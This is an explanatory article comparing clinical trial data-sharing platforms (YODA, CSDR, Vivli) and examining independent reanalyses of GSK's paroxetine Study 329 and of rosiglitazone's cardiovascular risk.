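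The ban on downloads makes it hard to pool trials from different companies. On the first Johnson & Johnson platform, researchers had trouble uploading other trials' records, so some had to combine the company's patient-level data with published totals from the other trials. Researchers can now upload approved datasets, but if the other trials are in another company's secure environment, they need permission to take them out. If neither company lets its data leave, a pooled analysis is impossible even if both approve it. YODA grants some but not all requests for exceptions to the download ban. Applicants must explain why the platform is unsuitable and how they would protect the data elsewhere.

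A reanalyst should also check what the data package contains. In August 2018, YODA listed 270 Johnson & Johnson trials and had the statistical analysis plan for 90% of them and the annotated case report forms for 83%. However, Ross and colleagues classify 246 of the trials as having the data as collected, only five as having the analysis-ready datasets, and 19 as having no participant data. For most trials, then, the rheumatologist would have to work out for herself which patients counted as responders. This takes time, and if her total differs from the published one, she may struggle to find out why. But rebuilding the categories from the plan also makes her more likely to notice where the company departed from it.

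### GSK's portal and the growth of CSDR

In May 2013, the British drug company GSK opened an online system for requesting its trial data. An independent body was to judge the requests, but a group appointed by GSK would set up that body, according to Reuters Events' *GSK to make Trial Data Available Online*. GSK said from the start that it wanted the system to become broader and independent, with data from many organisations.

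In January 2014 the software companies ideaPoint and SAS launched ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, with GSK, Roche, Sanofi, Boehringer Ingelheim and ViiV Healthcare as the first sponsors. GSK moved more than 450 studies there, according to CPHI Online's *GSK Adds Detailed Clinical Trial Data to Multi-Sponsor Request System*. Lilly gave up its own website to join, and by September 2016 the site had thirteen member companies. In 2018 four research funders joined: the Gates Foundation, Cancer Research UK, the UK's Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Academics they had funded could now list trials there without handling requests themselves.

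An independent review panel assessed the proposals, and Wellcome provided its secretariat and oversaw the process. This was a clear improvement on a panel that originated in GSK, but the panel's approval was not enough to get GSK's data. GSK's policy requires proposals to be both approved by an independent panel and "accepted by GSK" (GSK, 2023). Its grounds for refusal, listed in CSDR's *Sponsor Specific Details*, include a potential conflict of interest and an "actual or potential competitive risk", which could cover many proposals. GSK also expects research teams to include a biostatistician and to study the medicine or disease that the original trial was about, which a straightforward reanalysis would do.

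One big advantage of CSDR was that researchers could combine several companies' data in a single workspace and analyse them there for free. But the average time from request to data was 200 days in 2018 and 139 days in 2019, according to CSDR's *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020). YODA's two 30-day periods are much shorter, though they are targets rather than averages and exclude the time lawyers spend on the contract.

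GSK's page on CSDR also describes how the company alters its data to protect patients. GSK replaces patient and clinic numbers with new codes and deletes free-text comments. It shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random interval of up to a year in either direction. It also deletes the original wording of an adverse event if coders have assigned the event to a dictionary term. GSK warns that these changes may prevent researchers from fully replicating its results.

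Losing the original wording matters most for a reanalysis of harms. In the back-pain trial, an analyst with only the codes couldn't tell whether a patient listed under "dizziness" had collapsed. The shifted dates are less of a problem for most purposes because each patient's events stay in the same order, but they make it harder to spot suspicious patterns across patients, such as a clinic that supposedly enrolled thirty people on one day.

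These deletions help protect privacy, because a comment or an unusual phrase can identify someone, particularly in a small trial. But a company that wanted to hide bad coding would make the same deletions.

### Who still uses CSDR

It is unclear whether CSDR as a whole still takes new requests. Its website was still online in 2026, with a page where the Japanese company Eisai described the studies it shares and invited enquiries about others. But GSK, which started CSDR, has directed new requests to Vivli since 2023.

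Many other members seem to have made the same move. Ten of the thirteen companies that belonged to CSDR in September 2016 have since turned down at least one request on Vivli, so they must have put trials there. The ten are Astellas, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Daiichi Sankyo, GSK, Lilly, Roche, Sanofi, Takeda and UCB. Some may use both platforms. AstraZeneca, which had its own portal, also directs outside researchers to Vivli now.

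These moves can slow research. Lilly's data have been on at least three systems since January 2014. Ventresca and colleagues took six and a half years to collect and analyse the heparin trials, and they blame part of the delay on sponsors' frequent changes of data-sharing policy. A researcher who wants to pool an old GSK trial with a new one might have to use both platforms.

### Vivli

Vivli, a nonprofit based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, launched its platform in July 2018. It accepts trials from anyone with suitably anonymised data. *Health Data Sharing Platforms* (Li, Hill and colleagues, 2022) counted 25 companies, 12 universities and nonprofit foundations, and three government platforms among its contributors, with more than 6,600 trials. Several of the authors work for Vivli, which they describe as a neutral party that balances the interests of everyone involved.

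The organisations that contribute data to Vivli keep most of the power over access. Vivli has each request reviewed under the contributor's requirements, so a request for data from six companies may have to satisfy six sets of rules. Contributors can choose whether to use an independent review panel, according to Vivli's *News & Events*. Pfizer says it manages requests for its data together with Vivli.

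Some contributors let researchers download the data, which is much more convenient and makes pooling easy, while others restrict them to Vivli's secure environment. Access is free. Besides the participant data, researchers usually get the protocol, the statistical analysis plan, a guide to the variables and, for company trials, the clinical study report. For studies completed in or after 2007, GSK also supplies the analysis-ready dataset, which was missing from most Johnson & Johnson trials on YODA. But GSK limits access to 12 months (GSK, 2025).

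### Why companies refuse requests on Vivli

Vivli publishes refusals and the reasons for them. Its *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* has 156 entries up to 28 February 2025, not counting cases in which a contributor withheld only some of the trials in a request. Each entry is a refusal by one contributor, so a project that needed data from several companies can appear more than once.

The most common reason, with 27 entries, was that the request fell outside the contributor's data-sharing policy. Another 19 requests competed with the contributor's own plans for publication, and nine of these refusals came from Boehringer Ingelheim. In 14 cases the contributor lacked the legal right to share the data, and in 14 others it said that the proposal lacked "clear scientific merit". Eight refusals were for a conflict of interest or competitive risk. Privacy is the usual argument for having managed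 access at all, but only five refusals were because someone might identify a patient. (This doesn't mean that privacy rarely matters, since companies may never list the trials that are hardest to anonymise.)

Refusals based on publication plans are a particular problem. If a company can refuse access whenever it plans a paper, it can stop others from using the data to study a question for as long as it likes. It's still fair for the people who ran a trial to get the first chance to write it up.

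Several of the refused projects were attempts to check trials. One group wanted to reanalyse the main studies behind medicines assessed by the European Medicines Agency. Pfizer and Regeneron both said this lacked clear scientific merit. Regeneron gave the same reason for refusing data to a "Randomized Controlled Trial Data Availability and Re-Analysis Project". Daiichi Sankyo also refused that project data, because of ongoing regulatory activities. The Medical Research Council, a public funder with no product to sell, found no clear merit in a proposal for "Independent Integrity Checking of Clinical Trials".

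The list gives only titles, so we can't tell whether these proposals were any good, and some may have lacked a proper plan. But the titles describe work that would test a sponsor's claims, and a sponsor is a poor judge of its merit. Yale's reviewers might also have rejected these proposals, but they would have had less motive to do so.

In an April 2026 edition of the list, Vivli records that Regeneron turned down a request to reanalyse survival in major cancer trials as outside its policy. Pfizer also refused data for a reanalysis comparing its antifungal drug voriconazole with an older treatment, saying that legal, contractual or consent terms prevented sharing. That may well be true, because old consent forms often didn't mention outside researchers, but an applicant can't easily check it.

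One refusal by Sanofi shows how hard it can be to separate patients' interests from a company's. Researchers wanted to study whether enzyme replacement therapy is effective, and worth its cost, in late-onset Pompe disease, a rare inherited muscle disorder. Sanofi, which sells such therapies, said the research was not in patients' best interests. Patients might suffer if a flawed study led insurers to stop paying for their treatment, but they might also benefit from knowing how well it works. At YODA, Sanofi could have made its argument to Yale, and Yale would have decided.

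Projects that need data from several companies are especially vulnerable to refusals. One such project proposed to examine which patients respond to antidepressants rather than placebo. GSK refused to share nine trials because the project competed with its publication plans, and Pfizer refused to share 16, calling the project commercial or litigious and outside its policy. If companies with weaker results are more likely to refuse, a pooled analysis of the remaining trials will make the drugs look better than they are.

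### The three platforms compared

Since much depends on the individual company at CSDR and Vivli, the table gives examples from the companies named.

| | YODA | CSDR | Vivli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Yale | Independent panel; GSK must also accept | Each contributor, which may use an independent panel |
| Company veto | None over proposals for listed trials | Yes, for GSK | Yes, for contributors that keep the decision |
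| Funding | Partner companies; free to researchers | Free to researchers | Nonprofit; free to researchers |
| Tools | Remote platform with R and Stata; downloads only by exception | Remote workspace with SAS and open-source programs | Secure environment, or download with permission |
| Delay before data are listed | Johnson & Johnson: at least 18 months after the trial, and after approval | GSK: up to six months after both publication and approval | Pfizer: 18 months after the main data collection ends, for approved or abandoned products |
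| Public record | Proposals, reviews, company assessments, decisions and results | Lead researcher and institution, once work begins | Researcher, institution, title and contributor; reasons for refusals |

YODA is the best of the three for checking a sponsor, because the sponsor can't veto a research question and the public can see how Yale reached its decision. But by far the fewest companies take part in it. Johnson & Johnson chose to give up control over access, while most large drug companies have preferred platforms that let them keep it.

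On all three platforms, companies generally share a trial's data only after regulators have approved the product or the company has abandoned it. GSK and Eisai also wait for the main results to appear in a journal. Companies have some reason to wait, since early release could help competitors or disturb a regulator's review. But this delay means the rheumatologist couldn't have obtained the back-pain data while regulators were still reviewing the drug. By the time she had applied for the data, analysed it and published the results, doctors might have been prescribing the drug for several years.

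## Study 329 of paroxetine in adolescents

Study 329 was a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, sponsored in the 1990s by the drug company SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000. In 2001 the investigators reported that the drug was effective and well tolerated. In 2015 an independent team examined the trial's records and concluded that it was neither. The two teams that reviewed Infuse were paid for their work, and the sponsor had agreed to the examination. The Study 329 team had no grant, included longstanding critics of the trial, and had to read GSK's files through a remote desktop.

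Twelve psychiatry centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 whose major depression had lasted at least eight weeks. They randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 to placebo. The main phase lasted eight weeks, and patients who had improved could continue for another six months. The centres excluded anyone who had a definite suicide plan or had attempted suicide during the current episode, so the patients presumably started at lower risk of suicide than depressed teenagers in general.

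The imipramine doses were high, averaging 206 mg a day, compared with 140 mg in six of the company's earlier trials in adults. About a third of the imipramine group left the trial because of adverse events, which made paroxetine look better by comparison.

The protocol had two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, a depression score that runs from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in the score from a starting average of about 19. The other was the share of "responders", patients whose score had at least halved or dropped to 8 or below. The company planned the trial to detect a 4-point difference between drug and placebo, which it considered large enough to matter to patients.

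### The 2001 paper

Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and 21 co-authors published the results in July 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for major depression in adolescents.

Paroxetine had not clearly beaten placebo on either primary outcome. The p-values were 0.13 for the fall in score and 0.11 for responders, and the paper reported both. The claim that the drug worked depended on four other measures that did reach significance: a single question about mood from the Hamilton scale (p = 0.003), the depression item from a diagnostic interview (0.049), the share of patients doctors rated much or very much improved (0.020), and the share in remission (0.019). GSK still lists these four results on its French website, according to *You Say Retractable, We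 Say Intractable* (Healy, 2026), a blog post by one of the reanalysts.

*No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) reports that in 2002 the FDA's reviewer called Study 329 a failed trial because neither drug had beaten placebo. According to New York's attorney general, doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for American children and adolescents that year, although the drug was not approved for that age group. GSK's marketing had described the trial as showing "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety".

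Healy describes an internal company document from 1998, made public at an FDA hearing in 2004, in which staff accepted that neither Study 329 nor a second trial showed the drug working in minors, but decided for commercial reasons to publish the favourable parts. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a wider set of civil and criminal charges. These included promoting Paxil, the drug's American brand name, for adolescents and helping to prepare and distribute a misleading article about this trial, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*. Critics also say a medical writer wrote most of the article, but its authors deny this.

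### Getting the data

In 2013 an international group of researchers launched RIAT, short for Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials. The group identified trials that sponsors had left unpublished or had misreported, and asked each sponsor whether it intended to publish or correct them. If the sponsor did not, RIAT encouraged outsiders to publish an accurate account from the trial's documents. They were to follow the original protocol and keep an audit record of which document each part of their paper came from.

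RIAT wrote to GSK about Study 329 and other trials on 14 June 2013, a month after the company opened its data request portal. GSK did not offer to correct anything, and later replied that the 2001 article reflected the honest views of its authors and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. Seven researchers then reanalysed the trial and published their account, *Restoring Study 329*, in *The BMJ* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015). They believed this was the first time an outside team had restored a misreported trial under RIAT.

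The reanalysis team already had much of what it needed, because GSK had put the clinical study report and most of its appendices on its website. Healy says this was a result of New York's lawsuit. To get the individual participant data, the team had to submit an analysis plan, which GSK approved in just over five weeks, in December 2013. After further negotiation, GSK also provided the case report forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages.

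The team could read the case report forms only on GSK's remote desktop. In *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, published in *The BMJ*, Jureidini and Nardo (2014) complained about the many passwords and about the single closed window, which outside software couldn't reach and which the reanalysts called the "periscope". The efficacy analysis required several spreadsheets to be open at once, and the window had little room for them. The case report forms were even harder to use, because the team could see only one page at a time and couldn't print, annotate or sort them. Effectively only one person could read them, with a colleague helping on unclear cases.

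Reading a third of the forms took about 1,000 hours, so reading all of them would have taken one unpaid reader about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. The team therefore chose the forms of 93 patients: the 85 whom the clinical study report listed as having withdrawn, and eight others whom it described as having become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these files. In one form, a slip of paper marked pages 114 to 223 as missing but gave no reason.

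GSK gave the team access to original case report forms, which reanalysts rarely get. But because of the restrictions on that access, nobody outside the company has checked the other 182 forms in this way. Preventing copying protects patients' privacy, but it is less clear how showing one page at a time does.

### Whether paroxetine worked

Of the 275 patients, 86 left the trial during the first eight weeks. The protocol's main method was to carry forward each patient's last recorded score, which was standard in the 1990s. The protocol also required an analysis of only those patients who had a score at week eight. The team followed the protocol's methods and, at the request of *The BMJ*'s reviewers, added multiple imputation, a newer method that estimates each missing score several times from similar patients' records.

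| Measure and treatment of dropouts | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score, last score carried forward | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.20 |
| Fall in score, week-eight patients only | 12.2 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 0.26 |
| Fall in score, multiple imputation | 12.5 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 0.24 |
| Responders, last score carried forward | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 0.27 |
| Responders, week-eight patients only | 80.6% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 0.13 |
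| Responders, multiple imputation | 73.3% | 70.2% | 70.1% | 0.24 |

(The last p-value looks like a slip, perhaps copied from the multiple imputation result for scores. Percentages that close would give about 0.86.)

Patients improved a lot in all three groups, and those on paroxetine improved by less than 2 points more than those on placebo, however the team treated the dropouts. The p-values come from a test of all three groups together. Under the protocol, the analysts could compare paroxetine directly with placebo only if this overall test was significant, a common precaution against false positives. SmithKline Beecham skipped the overall test and made only the individual comparisons. The primary outcomes were not statistically significant either way.

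The team found no discrepancies between its efficacy analyses and those in GSK's clinical study report, so a simple reproduction would have confirmed the company's numbers. The dispute is entirely about which outcomes should count. The reanalysts say they needed only the clinical study report to reassess efficacy. A careful reader of the 2001 paper could have done most of that reassessment using just the two primary p-values.

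The case for paroxetine therefore depends on whether the four extra measures were legitimate. Keller and nine of his co-authors defended them in a letter to *The BMJ* (Keller, Birmaher and colleagues, 2016). They say that the academic authors, rather than the company, added the measures before anyone knew who had received which treatment. Specialists had by then concluded that the Hamilton scale was poor at assessing mood in young people. According to the clinical study report, the measures were in an analysis plan drawn up about two months before the investigators learned the treatment assignments. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for this plan but never received it. The measures don't appear in any version of the protocol, although the company amended it for other reasons.

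An outsider can't tell who is right about the dates, but Keller and colleagues' argument is weak even if they are right. They call the four measures secondary outcomes, and a secondary outcome can suggest that a drug has some benefit but can't make a trial positive when it has failed on both primary outcomes. Their complaint about the Hamilton scale is also hard to reconcile with their strongest result, which came from one question on that scale. Two of the other three measures were variants of ones already in the protocol, and when the reanalysts scored those two as the protocol specified, the p-values were 0.13 and 0.16.

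The clinical study report covers 28 measures, each analysed in two ways, for a total of 56 tests comparing paroxetine with placebo. If the drug had no effect, one would expect two or three of these to be significant by chance. A p-value as low as 0.003 is less likely to arise by chance, but if the 56 tests were independent, the probability of at least one that low would still be about 15%.

The reanalysts overstate their conclusion when they call paroxetine "ineffective" in this trial, because the trial didn't show that the drug does nothing. In their analysis, Hamilton scores improved by 1.6 points more on paroxetine than on placebo, with a 95% interval of very roughly −0.7 to 3.9. The response rate was 11.5 percentage points higher, with an interval from about −3 to 26. Paroxetine may well have helped a little, although probably by less than the 4 points the company had been looking for.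 The 2001 conclusion was still wrong, because the trial failed to show that the drug works.

### Counting the suicidal events

The individual records mattered much more for harms. The table shows how many patients had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or injured themselves, according to each source. Le Noury and colleagues did no statistical tests on harms, so the last column gives the results of Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small numbers.

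| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | p, paroxetine against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 | about 0.21 |
| Clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 | about 0.07 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 | about 0.02 |

The reanalysis's imipramine and placebo figures each include one case that the team considered only possible.

Readers of the 2001 paper would have had trouble recognising even the first five as suicidal events, because SmithKline Beecham had used its own dictionary to code most such events as "emotional lability", a term that suggests mood swings. The reanalysts recoded the clinics' original wording with MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators and GSK now use. In MedDRA, such events are called suicidal ideation, self-harm or attempted suicide.

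The reanalysts also counted events from the taper period, when patients were supposed to come off their drug gradually over 7 to 17 days. The company had assigned some of these events to the trial's continuation phase, which left them out of the main results. One patient on paroxetine attempted suicide three days after stopping the drug. The company had classed this patient as a continuation-phase dropout, and the reanalysts moved the case into the follow-up to the main phase. According to the clinical study report, no patient left the main phase because of suicidality, but the reanalysts counted five who did on paroxetine, two on imipramine and one on placebo.

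The team read the case report forms of 93 patients and found further events that the company had never copied into its listings: 23 on paroxetine, 17 on imipramine and 10 on placebo. Twelve of the 23 on paroxetine were psychiatric. Fifty extra events seems few for a thousand hours of reading. The total number of adverse events on paroxetine rose from 265 in the 2001 paper to 481 in the reanalysis, but most of the increase came from appendices that GSK had already published. The 2001 paper listed only events that affected at least 5% of patients, whereas the reanalysis listed them all.

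The 2001 paper's grouping of events hid even more. It had no psychiatric category and put psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness, which are common whatever patients take, made up 54 of the 115 and 50 of the 65. Without them, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, so the ratio rises from less than two to one to about four to one. This calculation uses only the 2001 paper's numbers and needs no recoding. The reanalysis counted 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine, 63 on imipramine and 24 on placebo.

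Keller and his co-authors had disclosed that 11 patients on paroxetine had serious adverse events, compared with two on placebo, but added that the treating investigator considered only one of the 11 cases related to the drug. Such judgements deserve little weight in this trial because in some cases the investigator already knew which treatment the patient had received. One investigator, knowing that a patient was on placebo, declared the patient's suicidal event "definitely related" to the study medication, reasoning that the placebo hadn't worked.

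### Objections to the reanalysis

The reanalysts had more at stake than the teams that Yale chose for Infuse. David Healy had testified for plaintiffs in lawsuits over paroxetine. Jon Jureidini had criticised the 2001 paper in print for years, and a law firm had paid him to analyse GSK's documents in a class action over Study 329. Both declared this in the reanalysis. The team admitted that some of its members had come together because of doubts about the original conclusions. Keller and colleagues quote Jureidini as telling a reporter that the team couldn't protect itself completely from its own biases.

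The team's main defence was to follow the company's own protocol, which left it little room to choose methods that favoured a particular result. This works well for efficacy but badly for harms, because the protocol named no coding dictionary and gave few instructions, leaving the team free to choose where its choices mattered most. The team had also read the clinical study report before writing its plan, so it knew roughly what it would find.

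Keller and colleagues say that the two people who coded the harms knew which treatment each patient had received. Le Noury and colleagues say that the coders did not know. According to their paper, a research assistant copied out the clinics' descriptions without the drug names, Healy and Joanna Le Noury coded them, and the names were added only afterwards. They say they also coded the case report forms blind. Keller and colleagues offer no evidence for their claim, so Le Noury and colleagues' more detailed account seems more credible. Still, blinding is less useful if a coder has seen the cases before, as an expert witness in paroxetine lawsuits might have.

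The original authors also object that 93 patients chosen because they withdrew or were suicidal are not a random sample. This is true, and it biases the comparison, because the team read the forms of 33% of the paroxetine patients but only 25% of the placebo patients and so had more chances to find missing events on paroxetine. The effect on the totals is small, since the forms added only 23 events to the 481 the team had already counted from the clinical study report. With limited time, it also made sense to start with the patients most likely to have been harmed.

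Another charge is that the team arbitrarily relabelled respiratory symptoms as dystonia, a disorder of muscle control. The team suggested that a sore throat in someone taking this kind of antidepressant can be a sign of dystonia. But it counted 42 respiratory events on paroxetine, compared with 39 in the company's report, so it can't have moved many of them to other categories.

Including the days when patients were coming off the drug is more debatable. During that period, the team counted 47 adverse events, 15 of them psychiatric, in 19 paroxetine patients, and 10 events in nine placebo patients. Some of these were presumably withdrawal symptoms, which are a different problem from harm caused by taking the drug. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs to know about both, because every patient stops eventually. But reporting the suicidal events separately for the two periods would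 have been clearer.

Keller and colleagues are right that the reanalysts should have tested whether the differences in harms could be due to chance. The reanalysts had already written that they knew of no valid way to interpret such tests, and that the protocol called for descriptive statistics. But readers will want to know whether 11 against 2 could be due to chance, and without a test they may guess. The result also depends on a few judgements. The reanalysts named three patients whose classification was especially open to dispute. If all three had taken paroxetine and were removed, the count would be 8 against 2 and the p-value about 0.10.

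The reanalysts published worksheets showing how they coded each case and invited others to try different methods. A critic who thinks they miscounted can therefore say which patient they got wrong, though Keller and colleagues did not do so in their letter. GSK's version of the same events had been available only as codes and totals until lawsuits forced the release of more detail.

### GSK's reply

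GSK did not defend the 2001 paper when the reanalysis appeared. A spokesperson told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*Analysis of paroxetine trial sparks debate over access to trial data*) that the findings fitted the longstanding view that such drugs increase the risk of suicidality in young people. The label had carried clear warnings for more than a decade, so the company didn't believe the reanalysis affected patient safety. It also pointed out that it had given the reanalysis team the data.

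*Paroxetine and Study 329* (Sasich, 2015), a pharmacist's letter to *The BMJ*, notes that the FDA's website had already stated in 1998 that nobody had shown paroxetine to be safe and effective in children. The FDA later pooled the trials of this class of antidepressants in young people and found about twice the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the drugs as on placebo (risk ratio 1.96, interval 1.28 to 2.98). Keller and colleagues point out that the interval for Study 329 alone in that analysis ran from 0.42 to 33.21. The trial had too few events to settle the question, however they were coded. The FDA was able to settle it by pooling many trials because it had the companies' data.

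So the reanalysis probably protected few patients in 2015, and experts interviewed for Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* did not expect it to change prescribing. But GSK's reply doesn't address the years between the original article and the warnings. David Taylor, director of pharmacy at the Maudsley Hospital in London, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that doctors would very probably never have used paroxetine in adolescents if the investigators had published the trial as originally intended.

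### The journal's record

Critics had been asking the journal to retract the 2001 paper for years before the reanalysis. Its editor, Andrés Martin, refused in a letter of December 2012, five months after GSK's settlement, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *U. will not back retraction of prof's study* (2013). After the reanalysis appeared, Keller stood by his conclusions in The Brown Daily Herald's *Reanalysis of Paxil study sparks new round of criticism* (2015), and the journal left the paper unchanged. Anyone looking up the trial could find two peer-reviewed articles with nearly opposite conclusions, and the first carried no notice about the second.

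The journal acted only after a lawsuit. On 8 September 2025 George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who killed themselves after taking Paxil, sued the academy that owns the journal and its publisher, Elsevier. Murgatroyd used to work for the law firm that had paid Jureidini. He argued that the academy and Elsevier were breaking a Washington, D.C., consumer protection law by selling a fraudulent article, which cost $41.50 on the journal's website. On 30 September the journal published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about an article without withdrawing it. The journal gave no details of the concerns and said that a further review was under way. By then the paper was 24 years old and had been cited 451 times, and some researchers still cited it favourably.

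The academy would not say why it acted when it did. Jureidini and Murgatroyd both credit the lawsuit, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. Healy says the notice was very difficult to find on Elsevier's site until Murgatroyd complained to the companies and libraries that index medical journals.

A judge dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, the judge ruled that Murgatroyd had no standing because he hadn't plausibly shown that a journal article is a consumer good, meaning something people normally buy for personal or household use. The ruling did not address whether the article was accurate, and it left Murgatroyd free to try again. Healy says the academy then sought more than $100,000 in legal fees from Murgatroyd, which the court refused.

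In July 2026 Murgatroyd filed a new suit, the journalist Maryanne Demasi reports in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*. He now asks only that Elsevier attach a corrective notice that customers see before they pay for the article, and no longer seeks a retraction. As of early October 2026, a year after the journal began its own review, it does not appear to have announced any outcome.

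## Rosiglitazone and heart attacks

Study 329 was small enough for outsiders to argue over individual cases. The dispute over rosiglitazone, another GSK drug, was about heart attacks, which were so uncommon that many of the drug's trials recorded none. Researchers had to combine dozens of trials to look for an increased risk, and their results depended partly on how they combined them.

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, treats type 2 diabetes by making the body respond better to insulin. The FDA approved it in 1999. European regulators rejected it that year and approved it in 2000, but requested a long-term study of heart disease and deaths, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. This study became the RECORD trial. Annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006.

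### The 2007 meta-analysis

In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski, two researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, which pooled the results of 42 trials. The odds ratio for heart attack with rosiglitazone was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. The odds are the number of patients who had a heart attack divided by the number who didn't. When few patients have one, an odds ratio of 1.43 means a risk about 43% higher. The odds ratio for death from cardiovascular causes was 1.64, with an interval of 0.98 to 2.74.

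Nissen and Wolski had only each trial's totals, which they named as a limitation because they couldn't account for when each heart attack happened. Timing matters if one group stays in the trials longer, because those patients have more time to have a heart attack that the trial records. *Bayesian Random-Effects Meta-Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* reports on 54 rosiglitazone trials from a dataset presented to the FDA in 2010. In 66% of them, a larger share of patients dropped out of the comparison group than out of the rosiglitazone group. This difference could make a harmless drug look slightly dangerous.

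GSK's chief medical officer, Ronald Krall, replied in *The Lancet* that three large trials supported the drug's safety, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe. The FDA at first called the risk unclear, Managed Healthcare Executive (2007) reported. In July 2007 its advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated an increased risk, and the drug's American label gained a boxed warning that year. In 2010 European regulators suspended sales. The FDA kept the drug on the market but restricted it so that patients could get it only from specialty mail-order pharmacies.

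The FDA withdrew those restrictions in 2013 because of RECORD. The trial assigned 4,447 patients to rosiglitazone plus an older diabetes drug, or to two older drugs, and followed them for an average of 5.5 years. Hospital admissions and deaths from cardiovascular causes were almost equally common in the two groups, according to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*. For heart attacks alone, the hazard ratio, which compares rates over time, was 1.14 with a confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63, so the trial could neither confirm nor rule out the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had found. At the FDA's request, the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-examined RECORD's data and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. But many researchers had criticised how GSK designed and ran the trial,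 in which patients and doctors knew who was taking which drugs, and re-examining the data couldn't change how the trial had been done.

### Why rare harms are hard to pool

A meta-analysis normally compares the two groups within each trial and averages the results, giving more weight to more informative trials. This method fails when a trial has no events in one of its groups.

Suppose a trial gives rosiglitazone to 200 people and another drug to 100. One person on rosiglitazone has a heart attack and nobody in the other group does. The odds ratio can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by the comparison group's odds, which are zero. The usual remedy, called a continuity correction, is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (people with and without a heart attack in each group). Another version adds more to the larger group. Here it would add two-thirds to each of the rosiglitazone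 group's counts and one-third to each of the other group's.

| Heart attacks in the imaginary trial | Odds ratio, adding 0.5 | Odds ratio, correction by group size |
|---|---|---|
| One on rosiglitazone, none in the other group | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| None in either group | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With the 0.5 correction, the first row has a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 37, so one such trial hardly matters, though dozens can. In the second row's trial, nobody had a heart attack, yet adding 0.5 makes rosiglitazone appear to halve the risk, only because the rosiglitazone group was larger.

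Many analysts leave out trials with no events in either group because they can't show which treatment is riskier. Others object that this discards data from thousands of patients who came to no harm and may exaggerate the danger. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice affects many of the rosiglitazone trials. Of the 54 trials in the FDA dataset, 15 had no major cardiovascular events in any group and another 21 had them in only one. An analyst could calculate an ordinary odds ratio for only the remaining 18.

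Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that, with so few events, the pooled result can vary substantially depending on the method. According to the review *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, the 2007 finding on heart attacks lost statistical significance under some other, arguably more appropriate corrections.

### What the participant data showed

GSK's decision to share participant data let outsiders analyse individual patients' results, not just trial totals. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, requested data from 59 trials through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. They excluded 25 trials, mostly because these were shorter than 24 weeks or had no comparison group. Six of the 25 lacked usable adverse event codes. The team analysed RECORD separately because it included observational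 follow-up, which left 33 trials with 21,156 patients.

Their main outcome was a *composite* of heart attacks, heart failure, deaths from cardiovascular causes and deaths from other causes. Combining several kinds of event gives the analysis more cases. The table gives the paper's main odds ratios, with 95% intervals in brackets. For two outcomes the team also added trials for which it had only summary data, 103 in each case.

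| Outcome | 33 trials with participant data | With summary-only trials added |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61) | Not analysed |
| Heart attack | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) |
| Heart failure | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) | Not analysed |
| Cardiovascular death | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) | 1.12 (0.72 to 1.74) |
| Other death | 1.18 (0.60 to 2.30) | Not analysed |

Much of the 33% increase in the composite comes from heart failure, which 122 patients had on rosiglitazone and 80 in the comparison groups, so the figure doesn't answer the question about heart attacks. The increase in heart failure was the firmest result of the reanalysis and also the least controversial, because the FDA had issued warnings about heart failure in 2001 and 2006, well before the dispute began. When the team added RECORD, the ratio for heart failure rose to 1.75, while the ratio for the composite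 fell to 1.17.

Simply adding up the patients in all 33 trials would make rosiglitazone look protective, because 1.24% of those who took it had a heart attack, compared with 1.43% of the others. The pooled ratio indicates a higher risk with rosiglitazone because it compares patients only within the same trial. Presumably the trials with the most heart attacks, such as the longer ones, had proportionally more comparison patients.

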